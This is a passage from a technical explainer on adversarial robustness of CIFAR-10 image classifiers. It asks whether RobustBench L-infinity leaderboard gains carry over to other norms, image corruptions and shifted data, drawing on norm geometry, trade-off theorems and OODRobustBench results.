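# Do gains on the CIFAR-10 L-infinity robustness leaderboard carry over to other attacks, image corruptions and new data?

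## The leaderboard, the other tests, and how a carry-over is measured

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to mislead it. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A change that a person would hardly notice can make such a network classify a horse as a truck. A picture altered this way is usually called an adversarial example.

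The standard dataset for testing robustness is CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Researchers train on 50,000 of them and test on the other 10,000. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives 3,072 numbers. The best published clean accuracy (the share of unattacked test images that a model classifies correctly) is 99.50%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). Under attack, the best networks still misclassify about a quarter of the images.

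RobustBench, a public leaderboard that opened in 2020, ranks networks by how accurately they classify images altered by a fixed attack. A basic robust model from 2019 scores about 49%, and the current leader about 74%. The attack can change an image only within one particular limit, so it is an open question whether higher-ranked networks are also better at resisting attacks under other limits, classifying noisy or foggy images, and recognising photographs from other sources.

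### Threat models, attacks and adversarial training

A threat model is the set of changes an attacker may make to an input. Researchers usually define the set with a norm, which measures the size of a change. Suppose an attacker shifts one colour value by 0.03, another by 0.04 and leaves the rest alone, on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). The L-infinity norm is the largest single shift, 0.04. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, 0.05. The L1 norm is the sum of the shifts, 0.07, and the L0 norm is the number of altered values, 2. The budget, written ε, is the largest change the threat model allows. RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 ranking uses an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each of the 3,072 values by up to 8 steps.

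*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the fraction of images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can compute that number exactly for a network of useful size. Researchers instead run attacks and count the images on which all of them fail. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might still succeed on some of those images. Badly tuned attacks have made many weak defences look strong.

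Most attacks build on projected gradient descent. The attacker starts from a random change δ inside the budget, computes how the network's loss $L$ (its measure of error) responds to each colour value, and moves every value a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. If a step leaves the allowed set, the attacker projects the change back into it. In symbols, for an image $x$ with correct class $y$ and a network $f$,

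$$\delta_{t} = \mathrm{proj}\big(\delta_{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(f(x+\delta_{t-1}), y))\big).$$

Adversarial training turns the same procedure into a defence. At each training step the developer attacks the current batch of images and then adjusts the network's parameters θ to lower its loss on the attacked versions:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big].$$

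The inner maximum contains a norm and a budget, so the developer has to choose a threat model before training begins. The question of carry-over arises because the network is trained against that threat model. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training iteration with the usual ten attack steps takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

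RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their step size automatically and use different loss functions. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to an image that changes the network's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. AutoAttack runs the four in sequence, each on the images that withstood the previous ones, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if it withstands all four.

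### RobustBench's rules and the 8/255 convention

For CIFAR-10, RobustBench keeps separate rankings for L-infinity attacks at 8/255, L2 attacks at 0.5, and common corruptions. Common corruptions are image damage that no adversary designed, such as noise, blur, fog and compression. The usual test set for them is CIFAR-10-C. The corruption score averages accuracy over types and severities of damage, whereas the AutoAttack scores in the other two rankings reflect the worst change the attacks could find for each image.

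Croce and colleagues exclude from the leaderboard classifiers whose gradients are zero, classifiers with random components, and classifiers that solve an optimisation problem each time they label an image. They do so because such designs often make standard attacks fail without making the model much harder to fool, and because no standard test measures their robustness reliably. They acknowledge that these exclusions may bias the leaderboard. The exclusions also mean that the collection's evidence about carry-over covers only deterministic networks, nearly all of them adversarially trained. It does not extend to, for example, defences that clean up an image with a random process before classifying it.

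The budget of 8/255 is a convention. Aleksander Madry and colleagues used it for CIFAR-10 in the 2017 paper that made adversarial training the standard defence, and later papers kept it. Croce and colleagues write that they rely on thresholds "established in the literature", chosen so that an image's true class stays the same anywhere within the budget, but they don't give a derivation.

Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether attacked images keep their original class, using the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. An image counted as valid if two of the four labellers named the right class, or if one person did so with high confidence, and 727 images failed that test. Some of these had become ambiguous, and others clearly showed an object of the wrong class. If people would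 get right every image that the network got right, average human accuracy at this budget would be 90.46%. Three labellers from the research team are a small sample, and attacks on a robust network fool people more easily than attacks on an ordinary one. Still, the finding weakens the stated rationale for the budget. It also makes scores near the top of the scale harder to interpret, because a network that gained the last ten points would be matching labels that no longer fit the images.

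### The climb and the current standings

The tables that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues publish with the *RobustBench* software show how robust accuracy has risen. They don't include Madry's original network, so the closest starting point is a ResNet-50 from 2019, trained in much the same plain way, with 49.25% robust accuracy. TRADES, another 2019 method, balances clean against robust accuracy in the training loss and reached 53.08%. Carmon and colleagues added unlabelled photographs that year and reached 59.53%. Larger networks trained with extra photographs reached 65.87% in October 2020 and 66.56% in March 2021. Wang and colleagues trained on images from a better image generator and reached 70.69% in 2023, and Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024.

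Clean accuracy also rose, from 87.03% for the ResNet-50 to 93.68% for the 2024 leader. A network that recognises more clean images has more images on which it could withstand any kind of attack, so part of an apparent carry-over may just be better recognition.

As of May 2026 the tables had these leaders. The last column gives the score of an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, trained without any defence.

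| CIFAR-10 ranking | Leader | Network | Clean accuracy | Score | Undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 0.00% |
| L2, 0.5 | Wang and colleagues, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 0.00% |
| Common corruptions | Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2021 | WideResNet-18-2 | 96.56% | 92.78% | 73.46% |

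In a WideResNet's name, the first number is its depth in layers and the second is a multiplier for its width. The L-infinity leader trained on 500 million samples, drawn from a mix of 300 million distinct generated images and real CIFAR-10 photographs, with one real image for every seven generated. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The L2 leader, a network of 267 million parameters, used the same family of methods and was adversarially trained with tens of millions of generated images. The corruption leader combines small, compressed networks, and its developers did not use adversarial training. The best known method therefore differs between kinds of robustness, but that alone does not settle whether progress on one brings progress on another.

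The second-ranked model in the L-infinity table is a WideResNet-94-16 modified with MeanSparse, a technique that damps small variations in a finished network's internal features. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, and Bunzel therefore calls it the most robust model. The RobustBench table lists it at 73.10%, below the unmodified network. The likely explanation is that the table gives the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has achieved. (The 66.56% entry of March 2021, for instance, scored 66.58% under AutoAttack alone.) If so, a better-adapted attack lowered the score by more than two points and eliminated the model's advantage over the unmodified network. A gain can thus be specific to one attack program and fail to hold even for other attacks in the same norm at the same budget.

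The official standings have barely changed since. Bunzel counted 98 robust L-infinity models and 20 L2 models for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, none newer than 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still has the WideResNet-94-16 in first place. Wu, Song and colleagues reported better results at the 2025 AAAI conference in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, with 74.97% in L-infinity and 86.06% in L2, but RobustBench lists neither. They trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on images generated by Wang and colleagues.

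Bartoldson and colleagues used hundreds of training runs to fit curves relating robust accuracy to network size, amount of data and quality of generated images. The curves flatten near 90%, about where the team put human performance. The researchers estimate that reaching that level with present methods would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, a billion times what their own leading model needed. If gains on this test take so much computation, it matters a good deal whether they also bring improvements elsewhere.

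### Three outcomes that go by one name

Papers use "robustness under shift" for several different measurements. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes dataset shift, where the test images are corrupted or come from another source, from threat shift, where the attack, norm or budget differs from the one used in training. Combining this distinction with whether an attack is present gives three outcomes to measure separately.

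- *Clean accuracy on shifted images.* Nobody attacks. The network sees foggy photographs, or photographs from another collection, and either recognises them or does not. RobustBench's corruption ranking measures this.
- *Robust accuracy on shifted images.* The attacker uses the familiar budget, but starts from the foggy or unfamiliar photograph.
- *Robust accuracy under another attack.* The images are the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, and the attacker has a larger budget, another norm, or a way of altering pictures that no norm describes, such as shifting colours.

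A single network's accuracy can vary widely from test to test. Li and colleagues tested the WideResNet-70-16 that Wang's team had trained for L-infinity robustness. On the ordinary test set, it classified 93.2% of images correctly without an attack (clean accuracy) and 70.7% under L-infinity attack (robust accuracy). On shifted images, these figures were 76.0% and 44.4%. Its accuracy against six other attacks on the ordinary images averaged 35.8%.

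Robust accuracy on a set of images can never exceed clean accuracy on the same set, so the drop in robust accuracy from 70.7% to 44.4% combines two failures. The network correctly classifies fewer of the shifted images even without an attack, and attacks succeed more often on those it does classify correctly. Under attack, it still gets 58% of those images right, compared with 76% on the ordinary test set.

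A network may also do well on one outcome and very badly on another. The undefended network in the RobustBench tables has a robust accuracy of zero, yet in a small demonstration by Croce and colleagues it classified 74.4% of images correctly in the thickest fog of CIFAR-10-C. Three adversarially trained networks scored 38.8%, 22.0% and 31.1% on the same images. Fog is an unfavourable case, and Croce and colleagues note on the same page that adversarial training helps on average over all the corruptions. Testing only on fog would therefore understate how well robustness carries over, and testing only on noise might overstate it.

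### The same network, or the same method again

"It also works for L2" can mean two things. A researcher may test a network trained for L-infinity against L2 attacks without retraining it. Or the researcher may use the same method, including its network design, training images and settings, to train a new network against L2 attacks. Success in the second case is evidence that the method is a good way to train robust networks, but not that a network trained to resist one type of attack also resists another.

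RobustBench's norm rankings can only test the second case, because the several recipes that appear in both the L-infinity and L2 tables are always separately trained networks, as their differing clean accuracies show. Wang's WideResNet-70-16, for example, has 93.25% clean accuracy in the L-infinity table and 95.54% in the L2 table. Methods carry over very well by this standard. The seven strongest recipes that appear in both tables with the same network design rank in the same order in each. From the plain ResNet-50 to Wang's WideResNet-70-16, the L-infinity score rises by 21.4 points and the L2 score by 15.7, or 0.73 points of L2 for each point of L-infinity.

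This doesn't help a user who has already deployed a network, because an attack can come before the network is retrained. Finding out whether the deployed network's gains carry over takes a separate experiment, and the leaderboard offers little help because only three of the 75 robust networks in the L-infinity table also appear in the corruption table. Researchers have had to download the networks from RobustBench's collection, the Model Zoo, and run the other tests themselves. Others have built broader rankings. MultiRobustBench, for example, scores CIFAR-10 networks on nine types of attack at twenty strengths each, and ranks them by either average or worst-case performance.

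### How to put a number on a carry-over

Suppose a researcher has the leaderboard score $x$ and a second score $y$ for each of many networks, plots one against the other and fits a straight line. For robust accuracy on photographs from other sources, Li and colleagues' line is

$$\hat{y} = 0.64\,x - 6.30.$$

A network that scores 60% on the leaderboard test should score 32.1% on the new photographs, and one that scores 70% should score 38.5%. The slope, 0.64, is the number of points gained on the new photographs for each point gained on the leaderboard test.

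On this line, the gap between the scores grows from 27.9 points to 31.5 as the leaderboard score rises from 60 to 70. Better networks therefore lose more points under the shift, but they also keep a larger share of their robust accuracy, 55% compared with 53.5%. Any line with a slope between zero and one and a negative intercept has both properties, so readers need the slope to interpret reports of "larger degradation" in stronger models.

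R-squared answers a different question, namely how closely the networks follow the line. It is the share of the variation in $y$ that the line accounts for, and 1 means that every network lies exactly on it. A high R-squared is compatible with a tiny conversion rate. Imagine five networks with leaderboard scores of 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70, and second scores of 20.0, 20.5, 21.0, 21.5 and 22.0. R-squared is a perfect 1, yet ten leaderboard points buy one point on the second test. At that rate the whole climb from 49.25% to 73.71% would have been worth about 2.4 points. At a rate of 0.64 it would have been worth 15.7. The algebra makes the reason plain. With $r$ for the correlation and $s_x$ and $s_y$ for the spread of the two sets of scores,

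$$\text{slope} = r\,\frac{s_y}{s_x}, \qquad R^2 = r^2.$$

Shrinking all the differences in $y$ by a factor of ten cuts the slope tenfold but doesn't change R-squared. A strong correlation therefore means that $y$ is predictable, but the predicted score can still be bad. R-squared also depends on which networks are in the collection. Adding a few very weak ones widens the range of scores and usually raises R-squared, even if the scores of the leading networks are as loosely related as before.

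Rank agreement measures whether two tests put the networks in the same order, regardless of the size of the gains. One common version checks, for every pair of networks, whether the same one scores higher on both tests. The three robust networks in the fog demonstration have L-infinity scores of 49.25%, 53.42% and 59.53%, and fog scores, in the same order, of 38.8%, 22.0% and 31.1%. The order agrees for one of the three pairs. The example shows how a ranking can change between tests, but three networks and one corruption are too few to prove much.

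The last measure, effective robustness, applies to a single network. It is the network's actual score on the second test minus the score that the line predicts, and adversarial effective robustness is the version for robust accuracy. Suppose a network scores 60% on the leaderboard and 36.1% on the new photographs. The line predicts 32.1%, so the network is 4 points above its prediction. Another network scores 70% and 37.0%, which is 1.5 points below its prediction. The second network is still more robust on the new photographs, but a researcher looking for new ideas would want to know why the first does better than its leaderboard score predicts.

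None of these statistics identifies a cause. Networks high on the leaderboard tend to be larger, to have been trained on more images and to have better clean accuracy, so a line fitted across many networks can't separate the effects of these factors on the second score. Separating them requires experiments that change one factor and hold the others fixed.

### What each answer would predict

If leaderboard gains are general, a network that gains ten points at 8/255 should show much of that gain, without retraining, on tests quite unlike the one it was trained for. The order of networks should stay the same on those tests, among the top networks as well as between good and poor ones. Using more data or a larger network, with nothing else changed, should raise the other scores along with the leaderboard score, and by more than the rise in clean accuracy would explain.

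If the gains are specific to the convention, conversion rates should fall towards zero as the second test moves away from L-infinity at 8/255. Retraining with the same method for a new threat should provide the robustness that the original network lacked, and networks trained for other threats should score well above the fitted line. A negative conversion rate would be worse, because gains on the leaderboard would then come with losses on the second test.

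The answer may differ for other attacks, image corruptions and new data. For example, a network might remain robust to L-infinity attacks on new images but have almost no robustness to other types of attack on the original CIFAR-10 images.

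## What mathematics says about carry-over between norms and to random noise

Some carry-over follows from the definitions alone. If a network labels an image correctly under every change that one budget allows, it also does so under any other budget that allows only some of those changes. For CIFAR-10, this guarantee is small.

### The geometry of the budgets

Mathematicians call the set of all changes whose norm is at most ε a ball, whatever its shape. The L-infinity ball is a cube in 3,072 dimensions, the L2 ball is round, and the L1 ball is a diamond with its points on the axes. For a change δ to $d$ input values, the norms obey standard inequalities, which *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) gives in this form:

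$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

For $d = 3072$, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55.4. At a corner of the cube, every value has moved by 8/255, or 0.0314, so the L2 length is 55.4 × 0.0314 = 1.74. At the centre of a face, only one value has moved, and the length is 0.0314. The cube therefore extends far beyond the usual L2 budget of 0.5 in some directions, but the largest L2 ball that fits inside it has a radius of only 0.031.

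The table shows that much depends on how an attacker spreads a change. The L1 budget of 12 is the one that *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) used for CIFAR-10.

| Change to the image | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | L0 | Inside the 8/255 budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 96.4 | 3,072 | Yes |
| L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly | 2.3/255 | 0.50 | 27.7 | 3,072 | Yes |
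| L2 budget of 0.5, on one value | 127.5/255 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| L1 budget of 12, spread evenly | 1/255 | 0.22 | 12 | 3,072 | Yes |
| Twelve values from dark to full brightness | 255/255 | 3.46 | 12 | 12 | No |

An L2 change of 0.5 stays inside the cube if the attacker divides it equally among at least 254 values, about a twelfth of the image, but falls outside it if the attacker changes fewer values.

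L-infinity robustness at 8/255 guarantees robustness to L2 changes of up to 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual L2 budget, and to L1 changes of up to 0.031, less than a three-hundredth of the usual L1 budget. For L0 changes, it doesn't guarantee robustness to even a single altered value if that value moves by more than 8/255. The guarantee from L2 to L-infinity is better but still incomplete. A network that withstands every L2 change of up to 0.5 also withstands L-infinity changes of up to 2.3/255, which is 29% of the leaderboard's budget.

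Attacks do use the parts of each ball that lie outside the other. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) attacked ordinary networks with L1 and L-infinity budgets on CIFAR-10 and three other datasets. None of the adversarial examples from either attack lay inside the other attack's ball.

### Why a network can do better than the guarantee

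The guarantee assumes the worst possible network. To see what a more typical one might do, suppose that the decision boundary (the surface in the space of images where the predicted class changes) is flat near an image. The network's preference for the correct class is then a weighted sum, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, and each weight in $w$ measures the network's sensitivity to one colour value. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, work out the distance from the image to such a boundary in every norm. Three cases matter here:

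$$D_\infty = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_1}, \qquad D_2 = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad D_1 = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_\infty}.$$

The two extremes, L-infinity and L1, show why. An L-infinity attacker moves every input value by ε in the harmful direction, so the effects of all the weights add up. An L1 attacker does the most damage by putting the entire allowed change into the most sensitive value, so only the largest weight matters.

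Carry-over from L-infinity to L2 therefore depends on the ratio $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$, which lies between 1 and 55.4. An L-infinity distance of 8/255 corresponds to an L2 distance of 1.74 if the network is equally sensitive to all 3,072 input values, and 0.031 if it depends on only one. For weights that point in a random direction, a limit theorem by Franceschi and colleagues gives an L2 distance near 1.39 and an L1 distance of roughly 20, both well above the usual budgets.

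Real networks fit the L2 part of that picture much better than the L1 part. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, tested a WideResNet-70-16 trained only for L-infinity. On 1,000 test images, it had 65.6% robust accuracy in L-infinity at 8/255, 66.9% in L2 at 0.5 and 8.1% in L1 at 12. If its boundaries are roughly flat, its sensitivity must be spread widely enough to withstand most L2 attacks but still have peaks that an L1 attacker can exploit. The formulas suggest that these peaks remain because L-infinity training on a flat boundary lowers the sum of the weights' absolute values. One weight of 1 adds as much to that sum as a hundred weights of 0.01, so the training doesn't particularly favor removing the single large weight that an L1 attacker needs.

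### A case where one kind of robustness costs another

Greater robustness under one norm may carry over only weakly to another, or it may reduce robustness under the other. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that this trade-off is unavoidable in a simple artificial dataset.

The dataset has two equally common classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and each input has $d+1$ features. One strong feature, $x_0$, equals $y$ with high probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise. The $d$ weak features are independent normal variables with mean $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$ for a constant $\alpha$. Each weak feature contains almost no information about the class, but a classifier that adds them all up is right 97.7% of the time when $d = 3072$ and $\alpha = 2$.

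An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η, here 0.072, can shift every weak feature enough to reverse the sign of its average. The adding classifier's accuracy then falls to 2.3%, while a classifier that uses only $x_0$ keeps its accuracy. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip $x_0$ from +1 to −1, which reverses the second classifier's prediction. The same budget hardly affects the adding classifier, because the total of the weak features averages about 111 and the attacker can change it by at most 2.

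The theorem shows that no cleverer classifier escapes. Take an input of class +1 after the L-infinity attack. Its strong feature still points to +1, and its weak features now look like those of class −1. An input of class −1 after the L1 attack has exactly the same distribution: the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. The correct answers differ, so whatever a classifier gains on the one it loses on the other. Let $p_{+-}$ be the probability that it answers +1 on such inputs, and $p_{-+}$ the probability that it answers +1 when the strong feature points to −1 and the weak ones to +1. Its accuracies against the two attacks are

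$$A_\infty = \tfrac12(1 + p_{+-} - p_{-+}), \qquad A_1 = \tfrac12(1 + p_{-+} - p_{+-}),$$

and they sum to exactly 1. Other attacks within the same budgets may do more damage, so the average robust accuracy is at most 50%, which a classifier that always gives the same answer also achieves. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs of threats mutually exclusive perturbations. They prove a nearly identical result for L-infinity changes paired with small rotations and shifts of the image, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones.

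The proof requires that each budget be large enough to reverse one group of features completely, and that there be no intermediate features. Photographs probably do contain intermediate features. For instance, the outline of a truck covers a few hundred colour values and differs from its background by much more than 8/255, so neither attacker can easily erase it. Tramèr and Boneh write that their distributions are much simpler than real data and don't necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable.

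Their own CIFAR-10 networks show that L1 and L-infinity robustness are not strictly mutually exclusive at the tested budgets of 4/255 in L-infinity and 2000/255 (about 7.8) in L1. A network trained only on L1 attacks had 66.2% robust accuracy in L1 and 53.4% in L-infinity, a sum of 119.6%, compared with a maximum of 100% on the toy dataset. A network trained only on L-infinity attacks was lopsided, with 71.0% in L-infinity and 16.4% in L1. Training on both at once gave 65.7% in L-infinity and 62.5% in L1, about 4 to 5 points below the networks trained on each attack alone. The two kinds of robustness therefore conflict only mildly on real images, and an L-infinity network's low L1 robustness is mostly not a necessary result of its L-infinity robustness.

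Later work finds that robustness in the norms can conflict with robustness to other threats. *TaFD* (2026) considers attacks that shift an image's colours. To resist them, a network must have no sensitivity in certain colour directions. It must still tell the classes apart, so it relies more on everything else, which raises its total sensitivity and makes it less robust in the norms. The proof covers only changes small enough for a flat approximation to hold. Measurements in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), which start from an L-infinity-robust CIFAR-10 network, suggest that such conflicts can be one-sided. Training against attacks in the norms improved robustness to most "semantic" attacks, a group that includes natural-looking corruptions, whereas training on most semantic attacks reduced robustness in the norms.

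### L1 and L-infinity together cover the norms between them

Croce and Hein's 2019 paper has a more encouraging result. Suppose a network withstands every L1 change up to $\varepsilon_1$ and every L-infinity change up to $\varepsilon_\infty$. An L2 attacker then has to leave both balls, which means moving at least one value by more than $\varepsilon_\infty$ and making the total movement exceed $\varepsilon_1$. The cheapest way is to move one value by $\varepsilon_\infty$ and spread the rest evenly over the others. The length of that change is

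$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\infty^2 + \frac{(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}}.$$

With an L1 budget of 12 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the guaranteed L2 radius is about 0.22 for any network. Nearly all of this comes from the L1 budget, because robustness to L1 changes of 12 alone guarantees an L2 radius of 12/55.4 = 0.217.

The two norms do much more together if the boundary is flat. Robustness in L-infinity then means that $|f(x)| \ge \varepsilon_\infty \|w\|_1$, and robustness in L1 means that $|f(x)| \ge \varepsilon_1 \|w\|_\infty$. The sum of the squared weights can't exceed the largest weight times the sum of their sizes, so $\|w\|_2^2 \le \|w\|_1\|w\|_\infty$, and therefore

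$$D_2 = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2} \ge \sqrt{\frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_1}\cdot\frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_\infty}} \ge \sqrt{\varepsilon_\infty\,\varepsilon_1}.$$

With the usual budgets the right-hand side is 0.61, more than the standard L2 budget of 0.5. Croce and Hein prove a slightly sharper version for every norm between L1 and L-infinity. Their exact formula gives 0.614 for L2, although the 2021 paper prints 0.6178. Their geometric argument is that a flat boundary that misses both the L1 and L-infinity balls also misses every weighted average of points in them, and these averages form a shape that contains a much larger L2 ball than either ball does.

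Neural networks don't have flat decision boundaries, so Croce and Hein tested in 2021 whether the flat-boundary formula still predicts their robustness. They briefly retrained a small L-infinity-robust network with several pairs of L-infinity and L1 budgets, chosen so that $\sqrt{\varepsilon_\infty\varepsilon_1}$ stayed near 0.62. The radius guaranteed without assuming flatness ranged from 0.13 to 0.44 across these pairs, but the resulting networks had similar L2 robustness, as the formula predicts. Tramèr and Boneh's experiments also support the flat-boundary approximation. If the boundary is flat, an attacker gains nothing by blending an L1 change with an L-infinity change. On the CIFAR-10 network they had trained for both, blending lowered robust accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

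This result doesn't conflict with the trade-off theorem, which concerns whether a classifier can have both kinds of robustness at all. It also doesn't help most leaderboard models. They have the L-infinity robustness the argument requires, but it also requires L1 robustness, and the WideResNet-70-16 above has very little of that, at 8.1%.

### From random noise to the nearest error

Random noise is not an attack, but the distance to the decision boundary affects it too. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, study Gaussian noise, which adds to each colour value an independent normal variable with standard deviation σ. Suppose again that the boundary is flat and lies at L2 distance $D$ from the image. Noise causes an error only if it carries the image at least $D$ in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Gaussian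 noise looks the same in every direction, so its component in that one direction is also normal with standard deviation σ. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the error rate μ and the distance are related by

$$\mu = \Phi(-D/\sigma), \qquad \text{or} \qquad D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noise sample has length $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} = 5.54$. A network can therefore be right on 99% of random changes of length 5.54 and still be wrong on a chosen change 24 times shorter, because almost all of the random movement runs parallel to the boundary.

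The formula also predicts that increasing the distance to the boundary from 0.23 to 0.33 would cut the error rate under noise of σ = 0.1 from 1% to about 0.05%. But $D$ is an L2 distance, and a network with an L-infinity distance of exactly 8/255 could have an L2 distance anywhere from 0.031 to 1.74. At σ = 0.1, the predicted error rate is 38% at the lower end of that range and practically zero at the upper end. Leaderboard gains should therefore carry over to noise to the extent that they increase L2 distance. The 8/255 guarantee does not cover noise at this level, which typically changes a value by about 25/255.

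One version of the argument does not assume that the boundary is flat. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a network misclassifies a share μ (below one half) of the noisy copies of an image, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. Making a network resist attacks on noisy images therefore requires reducing its errors in noise. For a median distance of 0.5 at σ = 0.1, the error rate has to be below about 3 in 10 million. However, the theorem concerns attacks that start from noisy images, while the leaderboard's attacks start from clean ones.

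For clean images, the formula relies on the flatness assumption, which Ford and colleagues checked. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. Most images lay close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most: the nearest errors found were farther away than its performance in noise implied. Part of that gap could come from the attack missing closer errors. If the rest is real, adversarial training improves robustness to noise by less than the formula suggests.

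The relationship can also fail. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which most pixels are pure black or white, an adversarially trained network classified 78.2% of images correctly under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Tramèr and Boneh found that the first layer of such networks had learned thresholds at about the size of the L-infinity budget. Smaller changes to a black pixel had almost no effect, but larger ones did, so the boundary was far from flat.

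### Fog and contrast

None of this extends to fog or loss of contrast, because the derivation depends on the noise being independent from one value to the next. Franceschi and colleagues show what happens without independence. For noise with covariance matrix Σ, scaled to a fixed total variance, the length of noise that a flat-boundary classifier can withstand is its L2 distance times a factor of order

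$$\frac{\|w\|_2}{\|\sqrt{\Sigma}\,w\|_2}.$$

For independent noise on CIFAR-10, the factor is about 55. It drops to 1 if all the noise lies along the direction to which the network is most sensitive. Fog brightens whole regions together, so the factor depends on how the fog lines up with the network's weights, which can't be inferred from the distance to the boundary.

Contrast is an even clearer case because it involves no randomness. Lowering the contrast moves a photograph along a straight line towards uniform grey. If the values in the photograph have a standard deviation of 0.25, halving the contrast moves it by 0.125 × 55.4 = 6.9, a little more than the noise in the example above. Suppose two networks have flat decision boundaries, both 0.5 from the photograph. If one boundary crosses the line to grey and the other runs parallel to it, the first network will misclassify the photograph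 once the contrast is low enough and the second never will, although their L2 robustness on this image is identical. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced accuracy on images with severe fog or low contrast.

### What theory leaves to measurement

Mathematically, there is no fixed conversion rate between gains on the leaderboard and gains on another test, because the rate depends on how developers achieve their L-infinity gains. Suppose, as an invented example, that a network with a flat boundary has 100 weights of size 1 and 2,972 weights of size 0.1. If a better training method shrinks every weight by a tenth and leaves $f(x)$ the same, the distance to the boundary grows by 11% in every norm, and the network also becomes more robust to random noise. If the method instead removes all the small weights, again with $f(x)$ unchanged, the L-infinity distance almost quadruples,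 so the network would rank far higher on the leaderboard than with the first method. However, the L2 distance grows by 14% and the L1 distance doesn't change.

Only experiments can show which of these is closer to what happens in trained networks, and there are examples of both. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) ranks defences by their robustness over a range of budgets in L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity. One model adversarially trained on L-infinity ranks first in that norm but in the bottom half in the other three. On ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, three models rank near the top in all four norms.

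## Collections of robust models tested under other norms and budgets

Theory doesn't settle how much of a leaderboard gain carries over to other attacks, but researchers can measure this by running new attacks on existing networks. *OODRobustBench*, which Li and colleagues presented at ICML in 2024, is the largest such study and covers 706 robust networks. Among them, leaderboard gains carry over almost point for point to a larger L-infinity budget, but much less well to L2.

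### How OODRobustBench works

Of the 706 networks, 396 are CIFAR-10 networks trained for L-infinity robustness at 8/255, 239 are CIFAR-10 networks trained for L2 robustness at 0.5, and 56 are ImageNet networks. The other 15 are CIFAR-10 networks designed to resist common corruptions or attacks that no norm describes.

Only 103 of these networks come from RobustBench, and 84 come from other published work. Li and colleagues trained the remaining 519 themselves, because the public collections contain few network designs. They took 20 designs, including older ones such as VGG and small ones such as MobileNet, and planned 15 versions of each per norm, varying the batch size, learning rate, weight decay and training loss. Because some of the results were abnormally weak, they dropped every network whose clean and robust accuracy added up to less than 110, which left 557. This threshold is lenient,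 as one of the networks they trained passes it with 80.4% clean accuracy and a robust accuracy of 39.0%, ten points below that of the plain ResNet-50 from 2019.

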